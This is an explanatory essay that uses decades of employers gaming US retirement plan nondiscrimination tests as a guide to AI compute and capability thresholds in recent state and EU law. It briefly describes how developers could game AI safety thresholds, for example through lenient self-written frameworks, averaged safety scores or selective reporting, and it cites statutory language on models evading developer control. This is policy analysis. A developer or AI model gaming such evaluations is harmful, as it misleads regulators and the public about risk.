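# Designing AI deployment tests that developers cannot easily game: lessons from retirement plan fairness tests

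## Retirement plan fairness tests and AI thresholds: the basics

The United States gives employers' retirement plans tax relief only if they pass a set of numerical tests, called nondiscrimination tests, which check that a plan does not favour highly paid staff. The tests go back to 1942. For decades, pension consultants have designed plans that pass them even though most of the money goes to the owners of the business, and Congress and the Treasury have revised the tests in response.

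Governments have recently begun to write numerical thresholds into AI law too. A developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computation has extra duties, and the largest AI companies have promised extra safeguards once a model's abilities pass a certain point. A rule is a bright-line test if it depends on a number, so that anyone with the data can tell a pass from a fail. Such tests have long been vulnerable to designing to the test, which means arranging a pension plan or an AI system so that it passes without serving the test's purpose. The AI thresholds are too new to have much of a record of this, but the pension tests have one going back more than eighty years.

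### The 1942 bargain

Tax relief for a pension comes mostly from delaying the tax. The employer deducts its contribution at once, the money grows untaxed, and employees pay income tax only when they withdraw it, often decades later and at a lower rate. This is worth most to people who pay high tax rates and can afford to lock money away, so without some condition, the subsidy goes to those who need it least.

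*Cross-Tested Defined Contribution Plans* (Orszag and Stein, 2001) recounts that before 1942 the tax code required only that a plan benefit some or all of a firm's employees. A plan could therefore cover only a handful of shareholders and senior managers. The Board of Tax Appeals, which then heard tax disputes, approved two plans for small groups of highly paid people, in 1939 and 1941. The Treasury considered such plans tax shelters with no social use and asked Congress to limit them.

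Congress responded in 1942 with two sets of rules. Minimum coverage rules required a plan to include at least some ordinary workers. Rules on contributions and benefits required the employer to give those workers amounts comparable, as a percentage of pay, to what officers, shareholders and other highly paid people received. Neither set would have been very effective alone. An employer could have met the coverage rules by enrolling the whole workforce and contributing a few dollars for each worker, or met the contribution and benefit rules by excluding ordinary workers from the plan entirely.

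Congress's purpose in making this bargain is less clear than the rules it enacted. Orszag and Stein find historical evidence for three readings. Congress may have meant to stop key employees from sheltering income, to reserve a subsidy for plans with some social benefit, or to encourage employers to set up such plans. By the time of the 1986 Tax Reform Act, the House Ways and Means Committee described the purpose as providing retirement benefits to low- and middle-income employees who might otherwise lack reasonable savings. A plan that covers the owner and most of the clerks may satisfy the first reading, because it no longer shelters only the owner's income, but still leave the clerks with very little in retirement. Whether the employer has gamed the test therefore depends on which purpose the test is supposed to serve.

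### Who and what the pension tests compare

The tests divide a workforce into highly compensated employees, who are owners or are paid above a yearly legal limit, and rank-and-file employees, who are everyone else. A cleaner is a rank-and-file employee, and so is an engineer whose salary is just below the limit.

They also have to deal with two different kinds of plan. A defined contribution plan pays set amounts into each employee's own account, and the employee gets whatever the account is eventually worth. A defined benefit plan promises a set pension at retirement, which the employer must fund. A typical promise is 1% of pay for each year of service. After thirty years, a clerk earning $40,000 a year would get a pension of $12,000 a year, and a manager earning $200,000 would get $60,000.

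That last example passes, and so does a defined contribution plan that contributes $1,000 for an employee earning $10,000 and $10,000 for one earning $100,000. Fairness in this body of law means equal percentages of pay, and the 1942 law did not require equal dollar amounts. The tests traditionally compare contributions in a defined contribution plan and projected pensions in a defined benefit plan, though the full calculation has many more steps and exceptions.

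Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to hit it. Under the simplest of the coverage rules, for example, a plan that covers every highly compensated employee must cover at least 70% of the rank and file, but it can be any 70%. Orszag and Stein point out that employers can game this by filling the quota with their lowest-paid staff. Suppose a firm has ten rank-and-file employees, five on $30,000 and five on $80,000, and contributes 10% of pay. Covering the seven lowest-paid costs $31,000 a year, about a third less than the $46,000 it costs to cover the seven highest-paid, and either plan passes. This is a mild case, since the lowest-paid are among the people Congress most wanted to reach, but the 70% figure is no longer a good guide to how much of the subsidy goes to ordinary staff.

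Specialists disagree more about how to fix the tests than about what is wrong with them. Edward Zelinsky, a law professor, would either abolish the nondiscrimination tests or replace them with a minimum contribution for every employee. Orszag and Stein, responding to him, wanted stricter tests instead, at least in the short run. But they agreed with him that the rules had grown too complex to work well, and that skilled planners were exploiting the complexity to favour highly paid employees.

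### The numbers in AI law

To train an AI model, a developer runs many calculations that adjust the model's numerical parameters to improve its outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled rather than the car's speed. A compute threshold is a legal line set at a certain number of these operations.

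President Biden set the first compute threshold for AI in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The thresholds that remain are in later laws.

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred million billion billion), including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates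 had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply to these companies, including the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it.

New York's law now uses the same two thresholds as California's. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The original version used compute to decide which developers were large, and the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The tracking service BillTrack50 lists the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

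Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor, which neither of the other states requires. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

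The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and can be contested. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A company can contest this presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk itself. A California developer whose model exceeds that state's threshold, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, cannot make a comparable argument, because the model counts as a frontier model regardless of its capabilities.

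These legislators did not expect the numbers to last. Recital 111 of the EU Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the compute threshold as an initial one, which the EU should adjust over time and supplement with capability tests. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first annual recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Those are largely the reasons for having a bright line at all. The list omits how well the line tracks danger, though the law elsewhere directs the department to keep the definition at the frontier of the technology. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a line drawn too broadly burdens fairly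 harmless models.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model performance in tests beyond which the developer must add safeguards. So far, the developer sets this threshold itself, whereas a legislature sets the compute threshold.

AI companies began publishing such thresholds voluntarily, in documents they call safety frameworks, and the three state laws now require large frontier developers to do so. Each law requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws themselves define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help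 with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The laws let the company decide what test result would signal that risk. In its framework, a company might commit to holding a model back until filters are in place if novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure much more successfully with the model than without it. The framework might or might not define "much more" as a percentage. No state requires a number, and when the threshold is only a phrase, the company still judges whether its model has crossed it.

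There is a case for this arrangement. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments face a dilemma, because early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. They say SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, since the companies hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check it. John Bailey's comparison of the three states, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), also calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach is spreading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, and its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

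New York penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. Anyone who comes from pension law will find this odd, as if each employer wrote and published its own nondiscrimination test and was then fined for failing it. A developer can avoid the penalty by building a safer model or by writing an easier framework.

### Three uses of a number

AI thresholds serve three different purposes, and a number that suits one may be useless for another.

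The 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds only determine whom the law covers. Compute is convenient for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, though it is a rough guide to danger. *The role of compute thresholds* recommends using such a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. If the number is badly chosen, the law misses a dangerous model or imposes paperwork on a harmless one.

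*Deciding whether a developer may deploy a model.* None of the three state laws sets a score above which a model cannot be released. The laws require large developers to explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Any capability threshold that blocks deployment therefore comes from the company's own framework. An error in this decision can put a dangerous model into use.

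*Reporting compliance.* Before or at release, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Regulators, auditors and rivals can use the reported numbers as evidence of whether the company did what it promised. The company can distort these numbers by choosing what to summarise, without changing the model.

A nondiscrimination test mostly resembles the decision to deploy an AI model, because the employer has already designed the plan and the test determines whether the plan gets the benefit it was designed to get. The closest AI equivalent of the pension tests is therefore the capability threshold. The better-known compute threshold corresponds to the preliminary question of which employers and employees the rules cover. Planners found ways around both the tests and the coverage rules. The table compares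 the parts of the pension and AI tests.

| Part of the test | Retirement plans | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass brings | Tax relief | Release without further safeguards; below the compute line, freedom from the duties |
| Measure | Contributions or pensions as a percentage of pay | Training operations; results of capability tests |
| Who or what counts | Highly compensated and rank-and-file employees | The original training run and later modifications; revenue, including that of affiliates |
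| Timing | Each year's contributions, or the pension projected to retirement age | Compute so far; last year's revenue; risk assessments up to release |
| Required minimum | Coverage of at least some rank-and-file employees | For large developers, a published safety framework |
| Rule about purpose | In some coverage tests, job groups must reflect real business criteria, and a list of names will not do | The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk |
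| Enforcement | Loss of the tax relief | Civil penalties in the three states; a yearly independent audit in Illinois |

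## How a retirement plan passes or fails

The two halves of the 1942 bargain are now two kinds of numerical test. Coverage tests compare the share of rank-and-file employees who are in a plan with the share of highly compensated employees who are in it. Amounts tests compare what members of each group receive from the plan. An employer has to satisfy both, and there is a further test for plans in which employees save part of their own pay. For non-owners, the line between the two groups was $160,000 of pay in 2026.

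### Who is in the plan

In the simplest coverage test, the employer divides the percentage of its rank-and-file employees that the plan covers by the percentage of its highly compensated employees that the plan covers. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Minimum participation standards*, the plan passes if the result is at least 70%. A plan that leaves out some highly compensated employees can therefore pass while covering a smaller share of the rank and file. Orszag and Stein note that a plan covering half of the highly compensated employees needs to cover only 35% of the rank and file.

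An employer that misses 70% can still pass through the average benefit test, which has two parts. One part allows a lower ratio if the employer chose the plan's members by a real business criterion, such as job or location. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscriminatory classification test* (2024) sets two thresholds for this ratio. The upper threshold starts at 50% and drops by three quarters of a point for every whole point by which the rank-and-file share of the workforce exceeds 60%. The lower threshold starts at 40% and drops at the same rate, but not below 20%. In a workforce that is 80% rank and file, the thresholds are 35% and 25%.

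A plan at or above the upper line passes this part, and a plan below the lower line fails. For a plan between them, the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, decides based on the facts. A business reason for the grouping counts in the plan's favour, but wanting to spend less on pensions does not qualify. Oddly, the scale sets the lowest lines for employers with the largest share of ordinary workers.

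A plan can be above the upper line even with a low ratio, as one of the regulation's examples shows. An employer has 10,000 employees, 400 of them highly compensated. Its plan covers 100 of those 400 (one in four) and 600 of the other 9,600 (one in sixteen), so the second rate is 25% of the first. Because 96% of the workforce is rank and file, the upper line is 23%, and the plan is above it.

The test is less generous than this suggests, because its other part compares average benefits. The employer must calculate each employee's contribution or benefit rate as a percentage of pay, counting all its plans together and entering zero for anyone who gets nothing. The average for the rank and file must be at least 70% of the average for the highly compensated. Suppose the plan in the example contributes 10% of pay for each of its 700 members and nobody else gets anything. The average is then 0.625%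 for the rank and file and 2.5% for the highly compensated. The plan fails because the first average is just 25% of the second.

The employer can fix this cheaply, however, by adding a second plan that contributes 1.2% of pay for each of the 9,000 rank-and-file employees left out of the first. That would raise the rank-and-file average to 1.75%, which is exactly 70% of 2.5%. The employer would then comply with the rules while contributing 10% of pay for one group of workers and 1.2% for a group fifteen times as large.

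### What employees save for themselves

A 401(k) plan lets employees put part of their pay into a retirement account. For the coverage ratio, the Internal Revenue Code counts employees as benefiting from the plan if they are eligible to contribute. An eligible clerk who cannot afford to save therefore counts as covered, so the ratio alone would show very little about who gets the tax relief.

Section 401(k) deals with this by limiting how far the highly compensated employees can outsave everyone else. The employer expresses each eligible employee's savings as a percentage of pay. It then takes the average for each group, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) provides. If *r* is the rank-and-file average in per cent, the most that the highly compensated group may average is

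limit = the larger of (1.25 × *r*) and (the smaller of 2 × *r* and *r* + 2).

If the rank-and-file average is 4%, the first term is 5%. The second term is 6%, the smaller of 8% (double the average) and 6% (the average plus two points). The limit is the larger term, 6%.

Under the formula, the limit is double the rank-and-file average when that average is 2% or less. From 2% to 8%, the limit is the average plus two percentage points, and above 8% it is 1.25 times the average.

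| Rank-and-file average | Limit on the highly compensated average | Rank-and-file average as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 2% | 4% | 50% |
| 4% | 6% | 67% |
| 8% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 80% |

This is probably the best-designed of the tests, because it gives the owners a reason to care whether their staff save. An owner at the limit who wants to save more must raise the rank-and-file average, for example by explaining the plan properly or matching employees' contributions. But the limit applies to the average for highly compensated employees, not to each of them individually. If a firm has two such employees and the limit is 6%, one can save 12% of pay as long as the other saves nothing (a separate dollar cap applies to each of them).

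### What the employer contributes

Coverage also does not show how an employer divides its own contributions. A defined contribution plan that gives everyone the same percentage of pay has a safe harbour design, meaning the law treats it as passing without a test. Any other plan can use a general test based on what the regulations call rate groups.

An employee's allocation rate is the employer's contribution for the year as a percentage of that employee's pay. Each highly compensated employee has a rate group, which consists of that employee and everyone else, highly compensated or not, whose allocation rate is at least as high. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) treats each rate group as if it were a separate plan with no other members. Every group must pass a coverage test for the whole plan to pass.

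In an invented firm of ten people, the owner and a manager are highly compensated, and the two clerks and six technicians are rank and file.

| Employee | Pay | Allocation rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $250,000 | 20% | $50,000 |
| Manager | $170,000 | 6% | $10,200 |
| Two clerks | $30,000 each | 20% | $6,000 each |
| Six technicians | $60,000 each | 6% | $3,600 each |

The manager's rate group is everyone who gets 6% or more, which is all ten people. It covers 100% of both kinds of employee, so its ratio is 100% and it passes.

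The owner's rate group is everyone who gets 20% or more, which means the owner and the two clerks. It includes two of the eight rank-and-file employees (25%) and one of the two highly compensated employees (50%), so its ratio is 50%, short of the required 70%. It can still pass by the average benefit test. For a rate group in a plan that covers everyone, the regulation replaces the two thresholds, and the judgement between them, with a single threshold at their midpoint. This firm is 80% rank and file, so its two thresholds are 35% and 25%, and the group's 50% ratio is above the midpoint of 30%. The group also doesn't have to reflect a business criterion, though a plan's membership must under this test.

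The remaining step is to compare the average rates. Two of the rank-and-file rates are 20% and six are 6%, for an average of 9.5%. The highly compensated rates are 20% and 6%, for an average of 13%. The first average is 73% of the second, so the plan passes.

The plan favors the owner, who receives 53% of the firm's $93,800 in contributions but earns 30% of the payroll. If the firm had divided the same total as an equal percentage of each person's pay, the owner would have received about $28,000 instead of $50,000.

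The clerks' 20% makes this possible. If only one clerk received it and the other got 6%, the owner's rate group would have a ratio of 25%, below the 30% threshold, and the plan would fail. The Treasury's own regulation illustrates the same technique with a firm of six, so pension consultants did not have to discover it themselves. In the first example, everyone gets 5% except one highly compensated employee, who gets 7.5%. The plan fails because that person's rate group includes no rank-and-file employees. In the next example, one rank-and-file employee's rate goes up to 8%. The group's ratio rises from zero to 50%, and the plan passes as long as the averages do too.

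### When the total tips too far

In 1982 Congress added a check on where the money has ended up. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Special rules for top-heavy plans*, a plan is top-heavy when more than 60% of its accumulated value belongs to key employees, who are certain owners and well-paid officers. A top-heavy plan can stay qualified, but it has to meet extra requirements, mainly a minimum contribution for the other employees and a shorter wait before they have a permanent right to the employer's contributions.

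In the invented firm, the owner is the only key employee, assuming the manager has no stake in the business. If every year looked like this one, the owner would hold about 53% of the money in the accounts, and the plan would stay under the limit. It might not stay there for long, because when clerks and technicians change jobs and take their accounts with them, the owner's share of the remaining money rises.

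This is the only test that adds up dollars. The others compare headcounts or percentages of pay, which gives a plan designer much more freedom.

### What invites design

Every threshold in these tests is well below equality. A plan can pass with a coverage ratio of 70%, or with a far lower one if its average benefit ratio is at least 70%. Orszag and Stein observe that the average benefit test openly accepts a much lower rate of benefits for rank-and-file employees. They add that the employer can first adjust the averages for Social Security, the state pension. The adjustment is allowed because Social Security covers pay only up to a ceiling. The law therefore permits a contribution rate up to 5.7 percentage points higher on pay above the ceiling, which benefits only the owners if no one else at the firm earns that much.

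Some slack is sensible, because staff join and leave, people choose to save different amounts, and a test that required exact equality would fail many employers who had done nothing wrong. But once the threshold is public, any employer can use the slack, including those that don't need it. The firm above could afford equal percentages, but its owner had no reason to stop at 90% or 80% when 73% was enough to pass.

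The averages also leave out how much each person earns. Orszag and Stein point out that the average benefit test averages individual rates instead of dividing a group's total contributions by its total pay. In the invented firm, each group happens to earn $420,000 in total. The highly compensated pair receive $60,200 in contributions and the eight others $33,600, so the rank and file get 56% as much per dollar of pay. On that measure the plan would fail. It passes because contributing 20% of pay for a clerk on $30,000 raises the average as much as contributing 20% for a technician on $60,000, but costs half as much.

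The firm could have given the 20% rate to any two of its eight rank-and-file employees. All 28 possible pairs produce the same test results. The two clerks are the cheapest pair. Choosing two technicians instead would have cost $8,400 more.

There is still a case for counting every employee equally. If the average were weighted by pay, an engineer on $150,000 would have five times the influence of a cleaner on $30,000, and an employer could pass by providing well for its engineers. Neither average is neutral, and the cheapest way to pass depends on which one the test uses. The same problem arises in testing AI models. If a safety score is the average over a thousand questions and ten of them concern biological weapons, a developer can raise the score without improving the model's answers to those ten.

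Employers also have some freedom to choose what they group together for testing. An employer may combine two plans and test them as one, provided it also combines them when testing amounts. If it runs separate lines of business, it may in some circumstances test each one separately. It may also treat slightly different allocation rates as equal. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, rates between 2.75% and 3.25% all count as 3%, unless the highly compensated employees in that range generally have significantly higher rates than the others. The employer also chooses which groups receive each rate. *X-TREME CROSS-TESTING*, a set of slides from ASPPA, a trade association of pension professionals, explains that the plan document defines these groups, and that standard-form plans no longer have a limit on how many they can contain.

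Most of these options have a legitimate use. For example, a company that has just bought another may well have two plans that make sense only when considered together. But a plan that fails under one permitted grouping can pass under another, and it only has to pass once. Each new option therefore makes the test easier to pass, even if the option is reasonable on its own, and companies that can afford a consultant to try them all have an advantage.

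The employer can even choose whether to run these tests on the contributions themselves or, by cross-testing, on the pension that each contribution would buy at retirement age.

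## Changing the measure: cross-testing and new comparability plans

A dollar in a 21-year-old's retirement account has 44 years to grow before the owner turns 65, while a dollar in a 60-year-old's has only five. Cross-testing takes this extra growth time into account, so a plan can fail badly when tested on contributions but pass comfortably when tested on projected pensions.

### From a contribution to a pension

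To convert a contribution, the employer grows it at an assumed rate of return until the employee is 65, turns the resulting sum into a yearly pension for life, and divides that pension by the employee's current pay:

projected pension rate = allocation rate × (1 + assumed return)^(65 − age) ÷ price at 65 of $1 a year for life

Suppose an employer contributes $600 for a 21-year-old clerk who earns $20,000, which is 3% of pay. At 8.5% a year, the $600 grows to about $21,730 by age 65. If $10 at that age buys $1 a year for life, the clerk's pension is $2,173 a year, or 10.9% of current pay. The employer also contributes $30,000 for a 55-year-old owner who earns $150,000, which is 20% of pay. That grows for ten years to about $67,800, which buys $6,780 a year, or 4.5% of pay. The clerk has the higher projected pension rate even though the owner's contribution rate is nearly seven times the clerk's.

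The employer uses the same pension price for everyone, so the comparison only requires the projected balances at 65. Orszag and Stein compare these balances for a firm whose owner is 60 and whose workers are all 21. At 8.5% a year, a contribution of 1% of a worker's pay grows to 36.2% of current pay by age 65. A contribution of 24.1% of the owner's pay grows to the same 36.2% in five years. Cross-testing therefore treats the two contributions as equal, leaving aside any separate minimum that the firm has to pay.

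This result depends heavily on the assumed return. At 5%, the owner could have only 6.7 times the workers' rate, instead of 24 times.

It also depends on dividing a pension in future dollars by pay in today's dollars. At 3% annual inflation, the clerk's $21,730 in 44 years will buy about what $5,900 buys now, and the owner's $67,800 in ten years will buy about what $50,500 buys now. The formula doesn't adjust for inflation, so it overstates the clerk's pension far more than the owner's.

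### A conversion meant for mixed plans

The 1942 law prohibited discrimination in a plan's "contributions or benefits". As Orszag and Stein explain, the kind of plan originally determined which of the two an employer had to test, so an employer could change the measure only by changing the kind of plan it offered.

Some employers, however, had one plan of each kind and wanted to test them together. They needed a common unit to compare contributions with pensions, and the IRS provided one in a series of rulings. Its 1970 ruling restricted the method to these mixed pairs, so an employer that combined two defined contribution plans still had to compare contributions.

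Accounts differ on when the method spread further. An industry white paper on BenefitsLink states that official guidance had allowed cross-testing since 1981. Orszag and Stein found the same statement in the writing of Brian Graff, who ran the American Society of Pension Actuaries. When one of them phoned him about it, he said that no formal written guidance let an employer cross-test a defined contribution plan on its own, but that at least some regional IRS offices permitted it. If so, whether an employer could cross-test such a plan depended for some years on which office handled it.

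The IRS settled the question in 1993 by explicitly approving the method for a single defined contribution plan, so an employer no longer needed a mixed pair of plans to justify converting contributions into pensions. The regulation, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.401(a)(4)-8 Cross-testing*, also lets an employer convert a defined benefit plan's pensions into contributions, so employers with either type of plan could use whichever measure the plan passed.

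The new rules also let employers split plans and recombine them for testing. At a Society of Actuaries forum in 1990, a benefits lawyer predicted that "we really won't know what the plan is until we're done" with the tests.

### One firm, four plans

The first cross-tested plans were age-weighted, so contribution rates rose with age for everybody. Consultants then developed the new comparability plan, a cross-tested plan that gives chosen groups, usually owners, much higher allocation rates. Orszag and Stein compare these two designs and two simpler ones in an invented firm with two owners and six other employees. Their figures are for 2000, when the legal ceiling on contributions was $30,000 a person.

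| Employee and age | Pay | Equal 15% of pay | Social Security adjustment | Age-weighted | New comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, 55 | $150,000 | $22,500 | $23,993 | $29,420 | $30,000 |
| Owner, 50 | $150,000 | $22,500 | $23,993 | $19,566 | $30,000 |
| Worker, 60 | $40,000 | $6,000 | $5,276 | $11,797 | $1,200 |
| Worker, 50 | $35,000 | $5,250 | $4,617 | $4,565 | $1,050 |
| Worker, 45 | $30,000 | $4,500 | $3,957 | $2,602 | $900 |
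| Worker, 25 | $25,000 | $3,750 | $3,298 | $750 | $750 |
| Worker, 21 | $20,000 | $3,000 | $2,638 | $600 | $600 |
| Worker, 21 | $15,000 | $2,250 | $1,979 | $450 | $450 |
| Total | $465,000 | $69,750 | $69,750 | $69,750 | $64,950 |
| Owners' share | 65% | 65% | 69% | 70% | 92% |

If everyone receives the same percentage of pay, the owners get 65% of the contributions, which matches their share of the payroll. The Social Security adjustment allows a higher contribution rate on pay above $76,200, and only the owners earn more than that. To keep its total spending the same, the firm cuts everyone's basic rate to about 13.2%, and the owners' share of contributions rises to 69%.

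Age-weighting raises that share by only one more point, and the younger owner is worse off. The plan is designed to give everyone the same projected pension rate, so a 50-year-old owner and a 50-year-old worker each get 13% of pay. The 60-year-old worker gets 29%, a higher rate than either owner gets. The three youngest get 3%, the minimum for a top-heavy plan, which is already more than they need to reach the projected pension rate. An owner who wanted a larger share would object that this design makes a 60-year-old expensive to employ and does little for a 50-year-old partner.

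The new comparability plan removes both problems by setting rates by group instead of by age. Owners get 20% of pay and workers get 3%. The 60-year-old worker's contribution drops from $11,797 to $1,200, while the younger owner's rises from $19,566 to $30,000. The firm spends $4,800 less than before, and the owners get 92% of the money.

### How the last plan passes

Orszag and Stein give the contributions for this firm but not the test itself. At their 8.5% return, the projected balances are as follows.

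| Employee and age | Allocation rate | Projected balance at 65, as a percentage of current pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers, 21 | 3% | 109% |
| Worker, 25 | 3% | 78% |
| Owner, 50 | 20% | 68% |
| Owner, 55 | 20% | 45% |
| Worker, 45 | 3% | 15% |
| Worker, 50 | 3% | 10% |
| Worker, 60 | 3% | 5% |

A rate group still consists of one highly compensated employee and everyone whose rate is at least as high, but the rates are now projected pension rates. The younger owner's group contains that owner and the three youngest workers. It includes half of the highly compensated employees and half of the rank and file, so its ratio is 100% and it passes.

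The older owner's group contains both owners and the same three workers. Its ratio of 50% is too low for the 70% test but above the midpoint threshold, which is 33.75% when three-quarters of the workforce is rank and file. The group therefore passes if the averages also pass. The average projected balance is 54% of pay for the workers and 57% for the owners, so the workers' average is 96% of the owners', above the required 70%.

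The same plan would fail if it were tested on contributions, because neither owner's group would include any workers. The three workers who allow it to pass the cross-test receive a total of $1,800 a year. The 60-year-old does not need to be in either group, so the firm can keep that worker's contribution at 3% with little effect on the result.

The argument for cross-testing is that an older person's money has less time to grow, so it takes a larger contribution to buy the same pension. Age does not explain why this firm gives a 50-year-old owner 20% of pay and a 50-year-old worker 3%, since both contributions have fifteen years to grow. The firm can treat them differently because the test compares groups, and the young workers are already enough to meet the quota.

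At 8.5% interest, a 3% contribution for a worker projects to a higher benefit rate than a 20% contribution for the owner if the worker is at least 23.3 years younger. Their age gap stays the same, so a worker who stays with the firm keeps helping the plan pass the test without ever getting the owner's contribution rate.

The firm must still employ enough young workers. If the 25-year-old left and the firm hired a 45-year-old on the same terms, the older owner's group would contain only two of the six workers. Its ratio would be 33.3%, just below the threshold, and the plan would fail even though no contribution rate had changed. The firm could fix this cheaply by raising the new worker's rate from 3% to about 9%, which would bring that person into the group.

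The assumed return matters even more. If it were 5%, no worker would be in either owner's group, and the plan would fail whatever the averages were. Passing therefore depends on an assumption about investment returns over the next four decades, which nobody can check until long after the owners have retired.

Consultants sold these plans openly. Orszag and Stein quote one firm's website, which advertised contributions as high as $30,000 for top executives with no increase for anyone else. They add that the legal ceilings on pay and contributions were often the only limits on what older owners could receive. When Congress was considering a ceiling of $40,000, they calculated that the contribution for each owner in their example could rise to $34,590 without the firm contributing any more for its workers.

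### What the IRS objected to

In February 2000 the IRS asked for comments on these plans in Notice 2000-14, *Review of Issues Raised By “New Comparability” Plans*. The notice described a typical plan as one that contributes 18% to 20% of pay for highly compensated employees and 3% for the rank and file, whatever their age or length of service. Such a plan passes because the employer has enough young rank-and-file employees whose small contributions are projected to grow into large pensions.

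In the notice, the IRS accepted that cross-testing had an analytical basis, but objected that rank-and-file employees in new comparability plans never had a chance to earn the higher rates as they got older. A 25-year-old on a low rate in an age-weighted plan can expect a higher one at 50, if the job and the plan last that long, while the same person in a new comparability plan will still be on 3%. The IRS was also concerned that employers who replaced an older plan with a new comparability plan might cut rank-and-file employees' rates substantially while raising those of owners and executives.

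The IRS suggested, as one possible remedy, requiring each contribution rate to be available to a nondiscriminatory group of employees. Existing rules already required this of employees' own savings and employers' matching contributions. Differences based on age or service would not count against a plan, so age-weighted plans could continue. The last two columns for the eight-person firm differ in whether an older worker has a right to an older worker's rate, and the remedy was aimed at that difference.

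The IRS's *New Comparability (Cross-Tested) Plans*, the proposed regulations that followed in October 2000, summarizes the public comments. Some commenters saw no need for change and pointed out that a number of employers had adopted these plans after having no plan at all. Others wanted larger contributions for rank-and-file employees. A third group questioned whether the plans should qualify at all, noting that highly compensated employees sometimes received more than 90% of the contributions. The 92% in Orszag and Stein's example was therefore within the range that commenters reported from real plans.

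### Could a defined benefit plan do the same?

The best-known defence of cross-testing is that it lets employers do only what they could already do by other means. Zelinsky made this case in *Is Cross-Testing a Mistake* (2001), in a symposium issue of the *Buffalo Law Review*. Orszag and Stein responded there, and he answered in a brief rejoinder, *Cross-Testing, Nondiscrimination, and New Comparability* (2001).

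Zelinsky starts from the ordinary defined benefit plan, in which an employer may lawfully promise all employees the same pension as a percentage of pay. Funding that promise costs much more for a 55-year-old than for a 21-year-old, so most of the money goes towards the pensions of older employees, who in a small firm are often the owners. Zelinsky argues that if this division of money is lawful in a defined benefit plan, there is no reason to forbid an employer from putting the same amounts into individual accounts. He considers it an advantage that the employer avoids the regulatory costs of a defined benefit plan. He defends new comparability plans similarly, because an employer could get the same result by combining several plans and other sophisticated techniques. In his view, the nondiscrimination norm is incoherent because the same division of money can pass or fail depending on how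 the employer structures the plans.

This works well for the age-weighted plan but less well for new comparability. In the eight-person firm, the age-weighted plan divides the money roughly as a defined benefit plan with a single formula would, apart from the minimum for the youngest workers. A single formula would also require the owners to fund a proper pension for the 60-year-old. To reproduce the new comparability plan, the firm would instead have to promise its 21-year-olds a pension rate 24 times as high as the 60-year-old's, and then honour those promises. Some combination of plans may come close, but needing several plans to imitate one does not show that they are equivalent.

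Orszag and Stein reply that the two kinds of plan differ in who bears the risk. In a defined benefit plan, the employer must cover the shortfall if investments do badly. The pension usually lasts for life, so the retiree is less likely to outlive the money, and a formula based on final pay keeps up with late-career raises. Most such plans also have federal insurance. In a defined contribution plan, the employee bears these risks, and in most cross-tested plans the employer can decide each year whether to contribute at all.

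If the 21-year-old's $600 contribution earns 5% a year instead of 8.5%, it will grow to about $5,100 by age 65, not $21,730. An employer that had promised the pension would have to cover the shortfall, but one that had only contributed $600 would owe nothing more, even though the test credits it with the full projected pension. The strongest objection to cross-testing seems to be that it counts a projected benefit as if the employer had promised it.

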